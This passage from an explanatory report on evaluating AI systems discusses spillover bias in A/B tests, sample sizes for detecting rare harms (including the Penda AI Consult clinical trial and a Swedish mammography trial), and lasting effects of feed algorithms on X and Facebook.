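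The trial would also give +4 points if the tool created jobs or destroyed them:

| | Jobs won by users | Jobs won by non-users | Total | Trial's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the tool | 100 | 100 | 200 | |
| The tool creates jobs | 140 | 100 | 240 | +4 points |
| The tool moves jobs | 120 | 80 | 200 | +4 points |
| The tool destroys jobs | 100 | 60 | 160 | +4 points |

The last row could happen if clients received so many AI-written applications that some gave up on hiring. The tool would then do nothing for its users, and everyone else would lose 40 jobs. A comparison of users with non-users cannot reveal this harm, because it uses the non-users' results as the baseline and so counts their losses as the users' gain. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, warn that evaluators could judge a policy successful when its only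 effect was to hurt the control group.

### When interference exaggerates an effect and when it hides one

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, use a simple model of interference:

outcome = α + β × (own access) + γ × (share of competitors or contacts with access) + random error

Here β is the direct effect, γ is the spillover, and the global effect is β + γ. In a trial that randomizes individuals, both groups have about the same share of treated competitors, so γ cancels out and the trial estimates only β. For the freelancers, β is +4 points and γ is −4.

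If β and γ have opposite signs, the trial estimate usually exaggerates the global effect. The estimate can also have the wrong sign when the spillover is larger than the direct effect, as with the writing tool that saved each user an hour but took an hour and a half of colleagues' time.

If β and γ have the same sign, the trial underestimates the size of the effect. Suppose 2% of people believe a false medical claim, and a chatbot repeats it to its users, who pass it on to friends. In a trial that gives half of a town the chatbot, 6% of users and 4% of non-users come to believe the claim, a difference of 2 points. If the direct effect β is 2 points and the spillover γ is 4 points when everyone has the chatbot, giving it to the whole town would raise the share to 8%. That is an increase of 6 points, three times the difference measured in the trial.

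Competition tends to shift the comparison group's outcomes in the opposite direction to the effect on the treated group, while contact between people tends to shift them in the same direction. Holtz and colleagues illustrate spillover through contact with a vaccination campaign that also persuades the friends of the people it reaches.

Learning between colleagues works in a similar way. A support worker who picks up a clearer explanation from an AI assistant can teach it to a colleague in the control group, which makes the assistant look less useful than it is. Flaws can also spread. If a programmer accepts insecure AI-written code, colleagues without AI may copy it into their own work, and both groups will then have the same flaw. This can happen even if nobody in the control group uses AI, so monitoring their use will not prevent it.

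### Airbnb's experiment on experiments

Assigning treatment by group, so that connected people or competing sellers all get the same one, reduces interference because most spillovers then stay within the group. Holtz and colleagues measured this reduction on Airbnb, where hosts compete for guests, though they tested a change in fees rather than an AI system.

Over six days in March 2019, Airbnb charged guests higher fees on treated listings and lower fees on control listings. Beforehand, the researchers had sorted 2.6 million listings into clusters of up to 1,000 that guests tended to view in the same search. In a randomly chosen quarter of the clusters, they assigned each listing to treatment or control individually. In the rest, every listing in a cluster got the same fee.

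| Assignment | Listings | Effect of higher fees on bookings per listing | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 647,377 | −0.345 | 0.013 |
| By cluster | 1,955,405 | −0.277 | 0.012 |

The gap of 0.068 bookings is 19.76% of the individually randomized estimate, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 29%. An earlier draft of the paper put the share at 32.6%. Holtz and colleagues think the gap arose because guests who saw both kinds of listing switched to the cheaper ones. Each switch counted twice, as a booking lost by a treated listing and one gained by a control listing. If Airbnb raised fees everywhere, guests would have no cheaper listing to switch to.

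Hosts probably didn't cause the interference by watching each other. In the month before the experiment, only 21.3% of them looked at another listing in their own area.

The 19.76% is a lower bound on the bias, because guests also compare listings in different clusters. The bias appeared larger where listings outnumbered guests (29%) than where rooms were scarce (12%), which makes sense because a scarce room gets booked whatever its fee. But the difference was not statistically significant.

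Cluster assignment needed three times as many listings to reach about the same standard error, and it can lose even more precision in a smaller market. Holtz and Aral (2020), in *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments*, simulated price cuts on 8,855 listings around Miami. Assigning treatment by cluster cut the bias by up to 62% but raised the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and chance error, by up to 75%. The estimate from a single clustered experiment there could easily have been further from the truth than the estimate from an ordinary one.

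Holtz and colleagues prove that, in their model, cluster assignment never increases the bias if the treatment moves demand in the same direction for every treated seller. An AI pricing tool may not meet this condition, because it could raise some sellers' prices and lower others'.

The right clusters also depend on how the effects spread, because hosts who compete for the same guests don't necessarily work together. *Experimental Design with Host Networks* (2026) describes a method for launching Airbnb features that hosts use collaboratively. The method randomizes whole networks of connected hosts and uses the offer of a feature to estimate its effect on compliers, those who use the feature only if offered it.

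### How treated users' data retrains the control algorithm

People can also affect each other without competing or meeting, if an AI system learns from all of them. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) gives the example of a video app that ranks videos by a weighted sum of two predictions: how likely a user is to finish the video and how long the user will watch. Short videos score higher on the first and long videos on the second. Suppose the app tests a version that gives more weight to watching time.

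1. Users with the new version see more long videos.
2. The app records how they respond and adds this to the same pool of data as the control group's responses.
3. It retrains its prediction models on the pool, which now contains more long videos than the old version alone would have produced.
4. The retrained models make different predictions for everybody.
5. The control group's ranking formula has not changed, but the predictions it uses have, so it recommends different videos.

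By the end of the test, the results no longer show what either the old or the new version would do alone, because each group's models have also trained on data from the other group. An AI model that stays fixed throughout a test avoids this problem, but many recommendation systems retrain continually.

*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias and reports signs of it in a system with millions of users. In a test that assigned whole countries to treatment or control, the new algorithm promoted recently published content. Control countries were more likely to engage with that content if their users had previously consumed much the same material as users in treated countries. People sharing posts across borders might explain some of this, although assigning whole countries should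 have limited such contact.

*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) argues that small rollouts are also often biased toward whichever version has most of the traffic, usually the old one. A new algorithm with few users may not get enough data to learn well, and creators have little reason to adapt to it. This delay in adapting could hide a harm. For example, if a new algorithm rewards inflammatory posts, creators may start writing more of them only after most users have it, so a test on 1% of users would miss the increase.

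### When the test still picks the better algorithm

A company choosing between two algorithms may only need a test that identifies the better one, even if the test's estimate of the difference is inaccurate. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) shows that whether a test identifies the better algorithm depends on how much each one explores. An algorithm explores when it tries options that may be worse in order to learn about them, and exploits when it picks whatever has worked best so far.

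One of their examples is a platform that recommends cleaning companies and learns from customers' ratings. Suppose company A satisfies 80% of customers and company B satisfies 60%. A "greedy" algorithm tries each company once and then always recommends the one with the better average. There is a 12% chance (0.2 × 0.6) that A's first customer is unhappy and B's is happy. A's average is then zero and B's always stays above zero, so the algorithm never recommends A again.

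In an A/B test against an algorithm that explores, this mistake soon disappears. The exploring algorithm keeps sending some customers to A, their good ratings enter the shared data, and the greedy algorithm switches to A. Meanwhile, the exploring algorithm gets worse results from the customers it sends to B as a check. The greedy algorithm scores higher in the test, but it would do worse if the platform used it for everyone.

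Li and colleagues prove that the test gives the wrong answer, on average, when a greedy algorithm competes against either of two standard exploring algorithms. The greedy algorithm's expected losses grow in proportion to the number of users when it runs alone, but stay below a fixed limit when the algorithms share data. The test still identifies the better algorithm when the other one loses because it explores too much, since sharing data does not stop it from exploring. The proofs cover simple algorithms that choose among a fixed set of options, so they suggest what can go wrong in a large recommendation system but cannot guarantee when its tests are safe.

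The company often won't know which case it is in. Li and colleagues suggest gradually giving the apparent winner more traffic and watching the average outcome across all users. If the average gets worse, the winner may have been relying on the other algorithm's exploration. Many companies already expand releases in stages, so this check adds little work, but it can miss the problem. The decline may appear only when the exploring algorithm has very little traffic left, and a seasonal change could hide it.

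### Separating or reweighting the data

The obvious remedy is to train each version only on its own users' data. Each version then has less data to learn from, which can hurt one version more than the other, especially if the groups differ in size. Brennan and colleagues explain that a company can avoid unequal groups by comparing two small groups of equal size and leaving everyone else on the old version, outside the analysis. Companies can also split the catalogue so that treated users see only treated items, but both groups then have fewer items to choose from.

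Si's alternative, weighted training, trains both versions on all the data but weights each record differently for the two versions. To get a record's weight for the new version, the analyst uses a separate model to estimate the probability that the record came from the treated group, then divides this by the share of users treated. Suppose half of users are treated, and 60% of the records about long videos and 40% of those about short ones come from treated users. The new version's models then give long videos a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and short ones 0.8. If the pool contains 100 records of each, the weighted totals are 120 and 80, the same 60:40 mix that treated users saw. The old version's models give long videos a weight of 0.8 and short ones 1.2.

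Si compared four ways of training the models in simulated tests with 1.28 million users each. The table shows the results for watch time when half of the users had the new version. The last column comes from separate simulations in which both groups had the same algorithm, so any significant difference was a false positive.

| Training data | Bias | Standard deviation across 100 tests | False positives at the 5% level |
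|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | −0.059 | 0.009 | 7% |
| None during the test (models frozen) | −0.047 | 0.008 | 6% |
| Separate for each group | +0.008 | 0.042 | 65% |
| Pooled and weighted | −0.005 | 0.012 | 9% |

Separating the data removed most of the bias but made the estimates almost five times as variable as those from pooled data. The usual standard error, 0.008, excludes most of this variation because it is calculated as if users were independent. But a chance difference between two separately trained models affects every user they serve. A company that separates its data and then uses an ordinary significance test will therefore report many effects, including harms, that don't exist.

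With only 20% of users treated, separate data had a bias of 0.021 and a standard deviation of 0.052, so its total error was about the same as with pooled data. Weighted training did much better in both cases, but it had a false positive rate of 45% for another outcome, the share of short videos. The evidence for weighted training comes from a simulation by its inventor, and a company would still have to train and run two sets of models.

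### Varying the share of people treated

None of these remedies directly measures what happens to people without the system. A two-stage design does. The researcher first randomly assigns each market a share of people to treat, including zero in some markets, and then randomly chooses who gets the treatment within each market. If Y(own access, share treated) is the average outcome, then

effect on non-users = Y(0, share treated) − Y(0, none treated)

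Comparing fully treated markets with untreated ones gives the global effect. If the freelancers' platform had many separate markets, success rates would be 10% where nobody had the tool and 10% where everyone did, so the global effect would be zero. Where half had it, the rates would be 12% for users and 8% for non-users, which is 2 percentage points lower for non-users than if nobody had the tool.

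Crépon and colleagues used this design to study job counselling in France between 2007 and 2010. The programme offered intensive help from private agencies to young graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months. The researchers randomly set the share of eligible job seekers offered counselling in each of 235 local labour markets at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The counsellors were human, but the same design would suit an AI job-search assistant.

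According to J-PAL's *Job Placement and Displacement*, a summary from the investigators' own research network, job seekers offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have stable work after eight months than others in the same area. An ordinary trial would have included only this comparison, and the programme would have looked like a success. But the job seekers who were not offered counselling were 2.1 points less likely to have stable work than those in areas without the programme. The net benefit to those offered counselling was therefore only about 0.4 points, and by 12 months even the difference within areas had disappeared.

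Only 35% of those offered counselling enrolled. Dividing 2.5 by 0.35 gives a gap of about 7.1 points between enrollees and similar people in the same area who weren't offered it. If displacement lowered the outcome by the same 2.1 points for everyone in treated areas, enrollees gained about 5 points compared with having no programme, and the 65% who didn't enrol lost 2.1. The average effect across everyone offered counselling is (0.35 × 5) − (0.65 × 2.1) ≈ 0.4, because the losses among those who didn't enrol cancelled most of the enrollees' gains.

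The evidence of displacement is weaker than J-PAL's summary suggests. The fall of 2.1 points was significant only at the 10% level. When Crépon and colleagues counted only fixed-term contracts of more than six months, the fall was 1.3 points and not significant. They also found no clear difference in displacement between areas with a quarter of job seekers treated and areas with three-quarters treated, although displacement should grow with the share treated. They suggest that the study may have been too small to detect a difference. An even split across the five shares would put only 47 areas in each.

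Other results fit the displacement explanation better. Non-users lost more in weak labour markets, and J-PAL reports a loss of 7.7 points where competition for jobs was strongest. They also lost more in occupations where they competed mainly with other eligible graduates. In other occupations, less educated workers may have lost jobs too, but the study had no data on them, and a two-stage trial can measure harm only to the non-users it follows.

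### Choosing a remedy

Some marketplaces can randomize both buyers and sellers and turn on a feature only when the buyer and seller in a transaction are both in the treated group. Holtz and colleagues note that this design reduces bias with little loss of precision. It could work for AI translation of messages between buyers and sellers, but not for an AI tool that sets a seller's prices, because every buyer sees the same price. Switchbacks expose a whole market at once, but they suit Airbnb poorly because guests often take days or weeks to book.

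The choice between assigning individuals and assigning clusters depends partly on the size of the study, because more data reduces chance error but not bias. Suppose individual assignment has a bias of 1 point and a standard error of 0.5, while cluster assignment has a bias of 0.4 and a standard error of 1.5. The total error, √(bias² + standard error²), is 1.1 points for individuals and 1.6 for clusters, so individual assignment is better despite its larger bias. With ten times as many people and clusters, the total errors become 1.0 and 0.6, so cluster assignment is better.

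A firm with only a few offices or cities may never reach that size. It can still run an individually randomized trial and report the result as the effect of giving the system to one more user. It can also keep one or two sites entirely without the system. If outcomes then fell much more among non-users elsewhere than at those sites, the firm would have reason to investigate before giving the system to everyone.

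## Calculating the sample needed to detect rare harms

A study with a valid comparison group can still miss a serious harm if too few people take part. The complaints and costly errors in the earlier examples happen to several people in every hundred. Deaths and serious injuries may happen to a few in every 100,000, and detecting a change in rates that low can require millions of people.

### The sample-size formula

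A study that tests at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. Setting the difference between two rates equal to 2.8 standard errors, and solving for the size of each group, gives the formula that Gan (2025) presents in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, p₀ is the rate without the system and p₁ is the rate with it. The first term is about 7.85.

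Suppose 0.3% of a clinic's patients die or go to hospital within two weeks, and an AI tool raises this to 0.375%. Then

n = 7.85 × (0.00374 + 0.00299) ÷ 0.00075² ≈ 94,000,

so the study needs about 94,000 people in each group. If a harm doubles from 1 to 2 per 100,000, it needs about 2.4 million in each.

| Rate without the system | People per group to detect a 25% rise | People per group to detect a doubling |
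|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28,000 | 2,300 |
| 0.3% | 94,000 | 7,800 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28 million | 2.4 million |

In every row of the table, detecting a 25% rise takes about 280 cases in the comparison group, and detecting a doubling takes about 23, however rare the harm is. A planner can therefore estimate how many people that group needs by dividing 280 or 23 by the expected rate. The company that withheld its assistant from 200,000 of its 20 million users would expect only two cases of a one-in-100,000 harm in that group, far too few to detect a doubling.

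The formula assumes that people's outcomes are independent, so when a study assigns whole clinics or clinicians, the planner has to multiply n by the design effect. The planner also has to guess the effect size in advance, and Gan warns that even a modest overestimate can leave a study too small.

### When a study finds no cases

If a study finds no cases of a harm among n people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the upper 95% confidence limit is about 3/n.

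If a study finds no cases among 9,000 people, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,000. At that rate, a service that handles 400,000 visits a year would have about 133 cases each year.

The rule assumes that the study would have detected any case that occurred. When a treatment is reported to have caused no serious events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

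The upper limit can also be much higher than any plausible risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of 6,000 patients who take a drug for six months without a case of liver failure. The rule gives an upper limit of 1 case per 1,000 patients a year. If liver failure normally affects 1 person in 100,000 a year, the study has ruled out only increases of more than a hundredfold.

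### The AI Consult trial

AI Consult checks a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it finds a problem. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built it into its medical record system. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and often work without a doctor to consult.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial of the tool in 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. The tool then used GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinicians to have the tool and 51 to use the same record system without it, and analyzed data from 9,347 patients.

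The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. It included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of six family doctors decided which cases counted as treatment failure. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which clinicians had the tool.

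Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), so the raw rates slightly favor ordinary care. But the adjusted odds ratio, which compares the odds of failure in the two groups, was 0.77, with a 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08. An odds ratio is close to a ratio of rates when the outcome is rare, so the adjusted estimate suggests that the tool cut failures by about 23%.

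### How the adjusted estimate can favor the tool

The most likely explanation is that the two groups of patients came from different clinics. The trial randomized clinicians, and chance left the groups very uneven within each clinic. At Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. Eight of the 16 clinics accounted for 70% of the patients whose clinician had the tool but only 32% of the others.

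If failures were more common at those eight clinics, the group with the tool would have had more failures even if the tool had no effect. Agweyu and colleagues do not report the number of failures at each clinic, so the failure counts in the first two rows below are invented, but the patient numbers and the totals are real.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Eight clinics with more of the tool's patients | 87 of 3,291 (2.6%) | 51 of 1,511 (3.4%) |
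| Other eight clinics | 15 of 1,402 (1.1%) | 43 of 3,143 (1.4%) |
| All clinics | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |

In this example, the failure rate is 22% lower with the tool in both sets of clinics but higher overall, because most of the patients treated with the tool attended clinics where failure was common. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis reduces the problem by letting the underlying failure rate vary by clinic and clinician.

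The clinics may not be the whole explanation. A raw count gives busy clinicians more weight than the model does, so a few busy clinicians with many failures could also have raised the tool's raw rate. Failure counts for each clinic and clinician would show whether they did.

Agweyu and colleagues add that the estimates favored the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it sounds, because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Kawangware, for example, had only 24 patients without the tool, so its estimate must come mostly from the other clinics.

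The adjusted estimate is more credible than the raw comparison, but its interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. The researchers had planned to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, assuming a design effect of 1.5. By the same method, detecting a relative fall of 23% would have required about 39,000 patients, four times as many as they analyzed.

### Better notes, similar outcomes

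The tool improved what clinicians wrote. When the panel reviewed notes from 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating with the tool were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan.

An earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, and the study compared 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, visits with the tool had 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

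In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the tool group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no outcome data.

Even a large fall in errors can change outcomes only slightly, because many patients recover whatever the clinician does. Korom and colleagues' results imply about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 20 of those errors would have led to treatment failure, the tool would prevent 3.6 failures per 1,000 visits. That improvement would be worthwhile, but a trial with the same design effect would need about 65,000 patients to detect it.

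The ratings may also exaggerate the improvement in care. The doctors saw only the notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller ones. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but only now recorded the answer would appear to make fewer errors. When Korom and colleagues had language models rate the notes, the estimated reduction in treatment errors was larger, at 19% to 22%. They acknowledge that this could be because AI Consult also uses a language model to assess notes.

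Clinicians also ignored much of the advice, which a test of the alerts alone would not have shown. In the later trial, the panel judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partially in 57%.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a Nigerian trial, AI assistance reduced the number of negative malaria tests but led to more negative tests for urinary infections and anemia. The assistance did not significantly increase detection of any of these conditions.

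### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

The summary of the 2025 AI Consult trial describes the tool as "safe", as does a press release from the University of Birmingham, one of the institutions involved, titled *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. In the paper's discussion, however, Agweyu and colleagues write that the trial was not powered to detect rare severe events, and that finding no difference should not be taken as evidence of equal safety.

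Their figures support the warning. Fourteen patients with the tool died or went to hospital, compared with 17 without it. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but the interval runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have cut the odds of these events by 70% or nearly doubled them. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the other. These 90 patients outnumber the 31 with a known serious event, and patients who had died or were in hospital may have been harder to reach by phone.

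Independent reviewers concluded that the tool had not caused any of the serious events. Even if they were right, zero cases among 4,693 patients is consistent, by the rule of three, with a rate of up to 1 in 1,600, or about 250 cases a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. The reviewers may also have misjudged some events, because they had to judge from each case what would have happened without the tool.

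Agweyu and colleagues say detecting modest differences in rare events might take more than 100,000 patients. One of them, Bilal Mateen, estimated about 139,000 in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. With 50,000 patients in each group, and before allowing for the design effect, the formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deaths and hospitalizations from 0.37% to about 0.48%. A trial of that size could still easily miss an increase of 10% or 20%.

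Some researchers try to interpret a nonsignificant result by calculating the study's power from the observed effect. Gan explains that this adds almost no information, because the p-value largely determines the calculated power.

### Testing for safety with a non-inferiority margin

The support centre would keep its assistant only if the whole confidence interval for the change in complaints lay below a preset limit, a 1-point rise. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test and the limit the margin.

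*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that used this approach for AI in breast cancer screening. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI supported the radiologists and was used to decide whether a scan needed one reader or two. The main outcome was interval cancer, which is cancer that screening missed and that was diagnosed before the next round. The researchers set the margin at a 20% increase.

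There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval was 0.65 to 1.18. Its upper end was below the limit of 1.20, so AI screening passed the non-inferiority test. This supports the conclusion that an increase of more than 20% is unlikely, which is more useful than finding only that there was no significant difference, as an ordinary test would have done.

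AI screening passed narrowly, and only because the AI group had fewer interval cancers. If the two groups had had identical rates, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.35 and AI screening would have failed. A system exactly as safe as standard screening would have only about a one-in-five chance of passing a trial of this size. Raising that chance to 80% would take more than 200,000 women in each group.

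For AI Consult, the upper limit for treatment failure, 1.08, would have met a 20% margin, but the upper limit for death and hospitalization, 1.94, would not have. Neither comparison is a non-inferiority test, because the researchers had not set a margin in advance, and anyone who already knows a result can choose a margin that it meets.

Mistakes that make the two groups look alike are especially dangerous in a non-inferiority trial because they can allow a harmful system to pass. Contamination can have this effect, and Hammad and colleagues note that random errors in recording a harm usually shrink the estimated effect too. These trials therefore need particularly strict control over who uses the system and careful follow-up of every participant.

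### Studying high-risk people or more frequent events

Researchers can reduce the sample they need by studying people at higher risk of the harm. If 3% of high-risk patients die or go to hospital, and AI raises that rate by a quarter, a study needs about 9,100 people per group instead of 94,000.

Studying high-risk people helps only if the AI multiplies existing risk. Suppose it instead adds 0.075 percentage points to everyone's risk, for example by occasionally suggesting a dangerous dose. Detecting a rise from 3% to 3.075% would take about 820,000 people per group, because the many events that would have happened anyway make the extra ones harder to detect. Researchers looking for this kind of harm should study people whose risk is otherwise low.

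As with any subgroup, the AI must not influence who counts as high-risk. Korom and colleagues looked separately at visits with a red alert, where the tool appeared to prevent 32% of diagnostic errors, compared with 16% across all visits. They could identify these visits in both groups because the software also ran for clinicians without the tool but hid its alerts from them. Clinicians with the tool learned to avoid red alerts, and the share of their visits that started with one fell from 45% to 35%. Their remaining red-alert visits may have been harder cases, so the two groups were no longer fully comparable. Selecting patients by age or by symptoms on arrival would avoid this problem.

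Researchers can also measure a more frequent event that tends to come before the harm. Korom and colleagues' figures imply treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. A study could detect that difference with about 750 rated visits per group, if visits were independent.

However, errors are a proxy outcome, and the AI Consult studies show that a change in errors may reveal little about patients' health. A rise in errors is a good reason to pause a rollout and investigate, but a fall is weaker evidence of safety because the AI may also cause harm that an error count misses.

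The measure also has to be hard to manipulate. Penda tracked how often clinicians left a red alert unresolved. Of the visits that ended this way, 68% had a treatment error, compared with 34% of visits that ended with a green signal. But Penda also showed clinicians how they ranked on this measure and coached them to improve. A clinician could improve the figure by changing the notes to satisfy the software, without changing the patient's care.

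### Pooling trials and adjusting for baseline differences

Combining trials in a meta-analysis can reveal harms that each trial is too small to detect. Ten trials like AI Consult's, each with the same estimate for death and hospitalization, would narrow the interval from 0.30–1.94 to about 0.57–1.03, which would indicate that a large increase is unlikely.

Analysts must compare the groups within each trial before combining the results. Hammad and colleagues warn that adding up the treated and untreated people across trials can produce Simpson's paradox, as in the clinic example.

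The trials must also record harms in compatible ways. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies a widely used guideline for reporting trials, cites a review that found 28% of 184 drug trials in leading journals gave no details of how they collected data on harms. Even the two AI Consult studies are hard to combine, because one asked patients whether they felt better after eight days and the other had doctors identify treatment failures over 14 days. AI trials may also each test a different model, so a pooled average could hide a harm specific to one of them. Researchers could reduce these problems by recording the model version and the same few serious outcomes in every trial.

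Adjusting for patients' characteristics usually adds little precision when the harm is rare. METR's developer experiment gained precision by adjusting for forecast task times because they predicted the actual times well. Few patient characteristics predict a rare event that well. When Agweyu and colleagues also adjusted for age, sex, diagnosis and other factors, the odds ratio for treatment failure moved from 0.77 to 0.72, but the interval, 0.50 to 1.03, was no narrower in relative terms.

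Adjustment is still useful for correcting chance imbalances, such as the uneven split of clinics. Randomizing separately within each clinic, as Penda did in the earlier study, largely prevents that imbalance.

### Using case reports to suggest harms

Individual reports can show how a system might hurt someone, even when cases are too few to estimate a rate. Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the earlier study, seven about patients in the tool group and five about others. Those numbers are far too small to compare, but reviewing each case was still informative.

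In one report, an infant with low oxygen levels died. The tool had produced several red alerts, but early in the rollout clinicians could not reliably see them. In another, a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and the tool did not suggest an alternative. Penda can check for both problems in other visits, and fix them, without waiting for a larger trial. Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm, but staff may not have recognized or reported every such case.

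Analysts can also compare the number of reports with the number they would expect by chance. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* describes this method for drugs. Suppose 500,000 people use an AI health app for a year, and a rare condition normally affects 1 person in 100,000 annually, so the company should expect five cases. If it receives 12 reports, it has good reason to investigate, because the probability of 12 or more by chance is about 0.5%. The app may still be harmless, because its users could be at higher risk than the general population, or news coverage could have prompted mistaken reports.

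Only three reports would not show that the app is safe, because many cases go unreported. The drug-safety method therefore includes a check that multiplies the count by up to ten. Three reports could then represent 30 cases, six times the expected number.

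## Measuring effects that build up or outlast the system

The AI Consult trial followed its patients for 14 days, and a company's A/B test may last no longer than that. Some effects take months to appear. Others remain after the system is switched off, so switching it off doesn't return people to the state they would have been in without it.

To see why, write an outcome as Y(past access, access now). The effect of the deployment then has two parts:

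Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)] + [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)]

The first bracket is what would change if the operator removed the system today. The second is what would remain afterwards. In this invented example, an AI tool helps radiologists look for tumours:

| Past year | Now | Tumours missed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI | 5% |
| AI | AI | 4% |
| AI | No AI | 7% |

Suppose an AI deployment reduces the share of tumours a hospital misses by 1 percentage point, but radiologists lose practice while using the AI. If the hospital measures the effect by switching the AI off, the share missed will rise by 3 points, 2 of them because of the lost practice. The AI will then appear three times as useful as it is.

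A lasting effect can also make a harmful system look harmless. If using the AI had given the radiologists a bad habit, they might miss 7% of tumours both while using it and after it was switched off, so comparing the two periods would show no effect.

### Switching X's feed on and off

In 2023 the social media platform X let users choose between a feed selected and ordered by an algorithm and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's cooperation. They paid active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

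Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, the default, and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore turned the algorithm on for some people who had not been using it and off for some who had.

| Outcome | Effect of switching on (points) | 95% interval | Effect of switching off (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritizing issues that matter to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.7 to +8.7 | +0.9 |
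| Calling the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | +0.8 to +10.2 | −1.0 |
| Not viewing Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | +1.8 to +13.0 | −0.8 |
| Following any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.5 to +7.0 | +0.2 |

None of the effects of switching the algorithm off was statistically significant, but that alone would not show that switching it on and off had different effects. An index of all the questions about policy and current events provides better evidence. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). If switching it off had fully reversed that effect, the estimate would have been about −0.12. It was +0.02, and its p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06.

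One possible explanation is that people changed which accounts they followed. The algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and fewer from news organizations, and people newly exposed to it began following more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that if these users saw a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would be 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of users who had never switched, so turning the algorithm off would not have removed those posts.

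However, no participant switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm and back again, so the experiment did not directly test whether the new opinions would last. Most people who started with the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older and better educated on average than those who started with the algorithm. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups may differ in ways they could not measure.

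Neither switch had a detectable effect on party identification or on hostility between supporters of the two parties. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that such deep political identities may take more than a few weeks to change.

### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

An earlier experiment had only switched the algorithm off. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed from September 24 to December 23, 2020, around the US presidential election. The journalist Mathew Ingram puts the sample at more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram. People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

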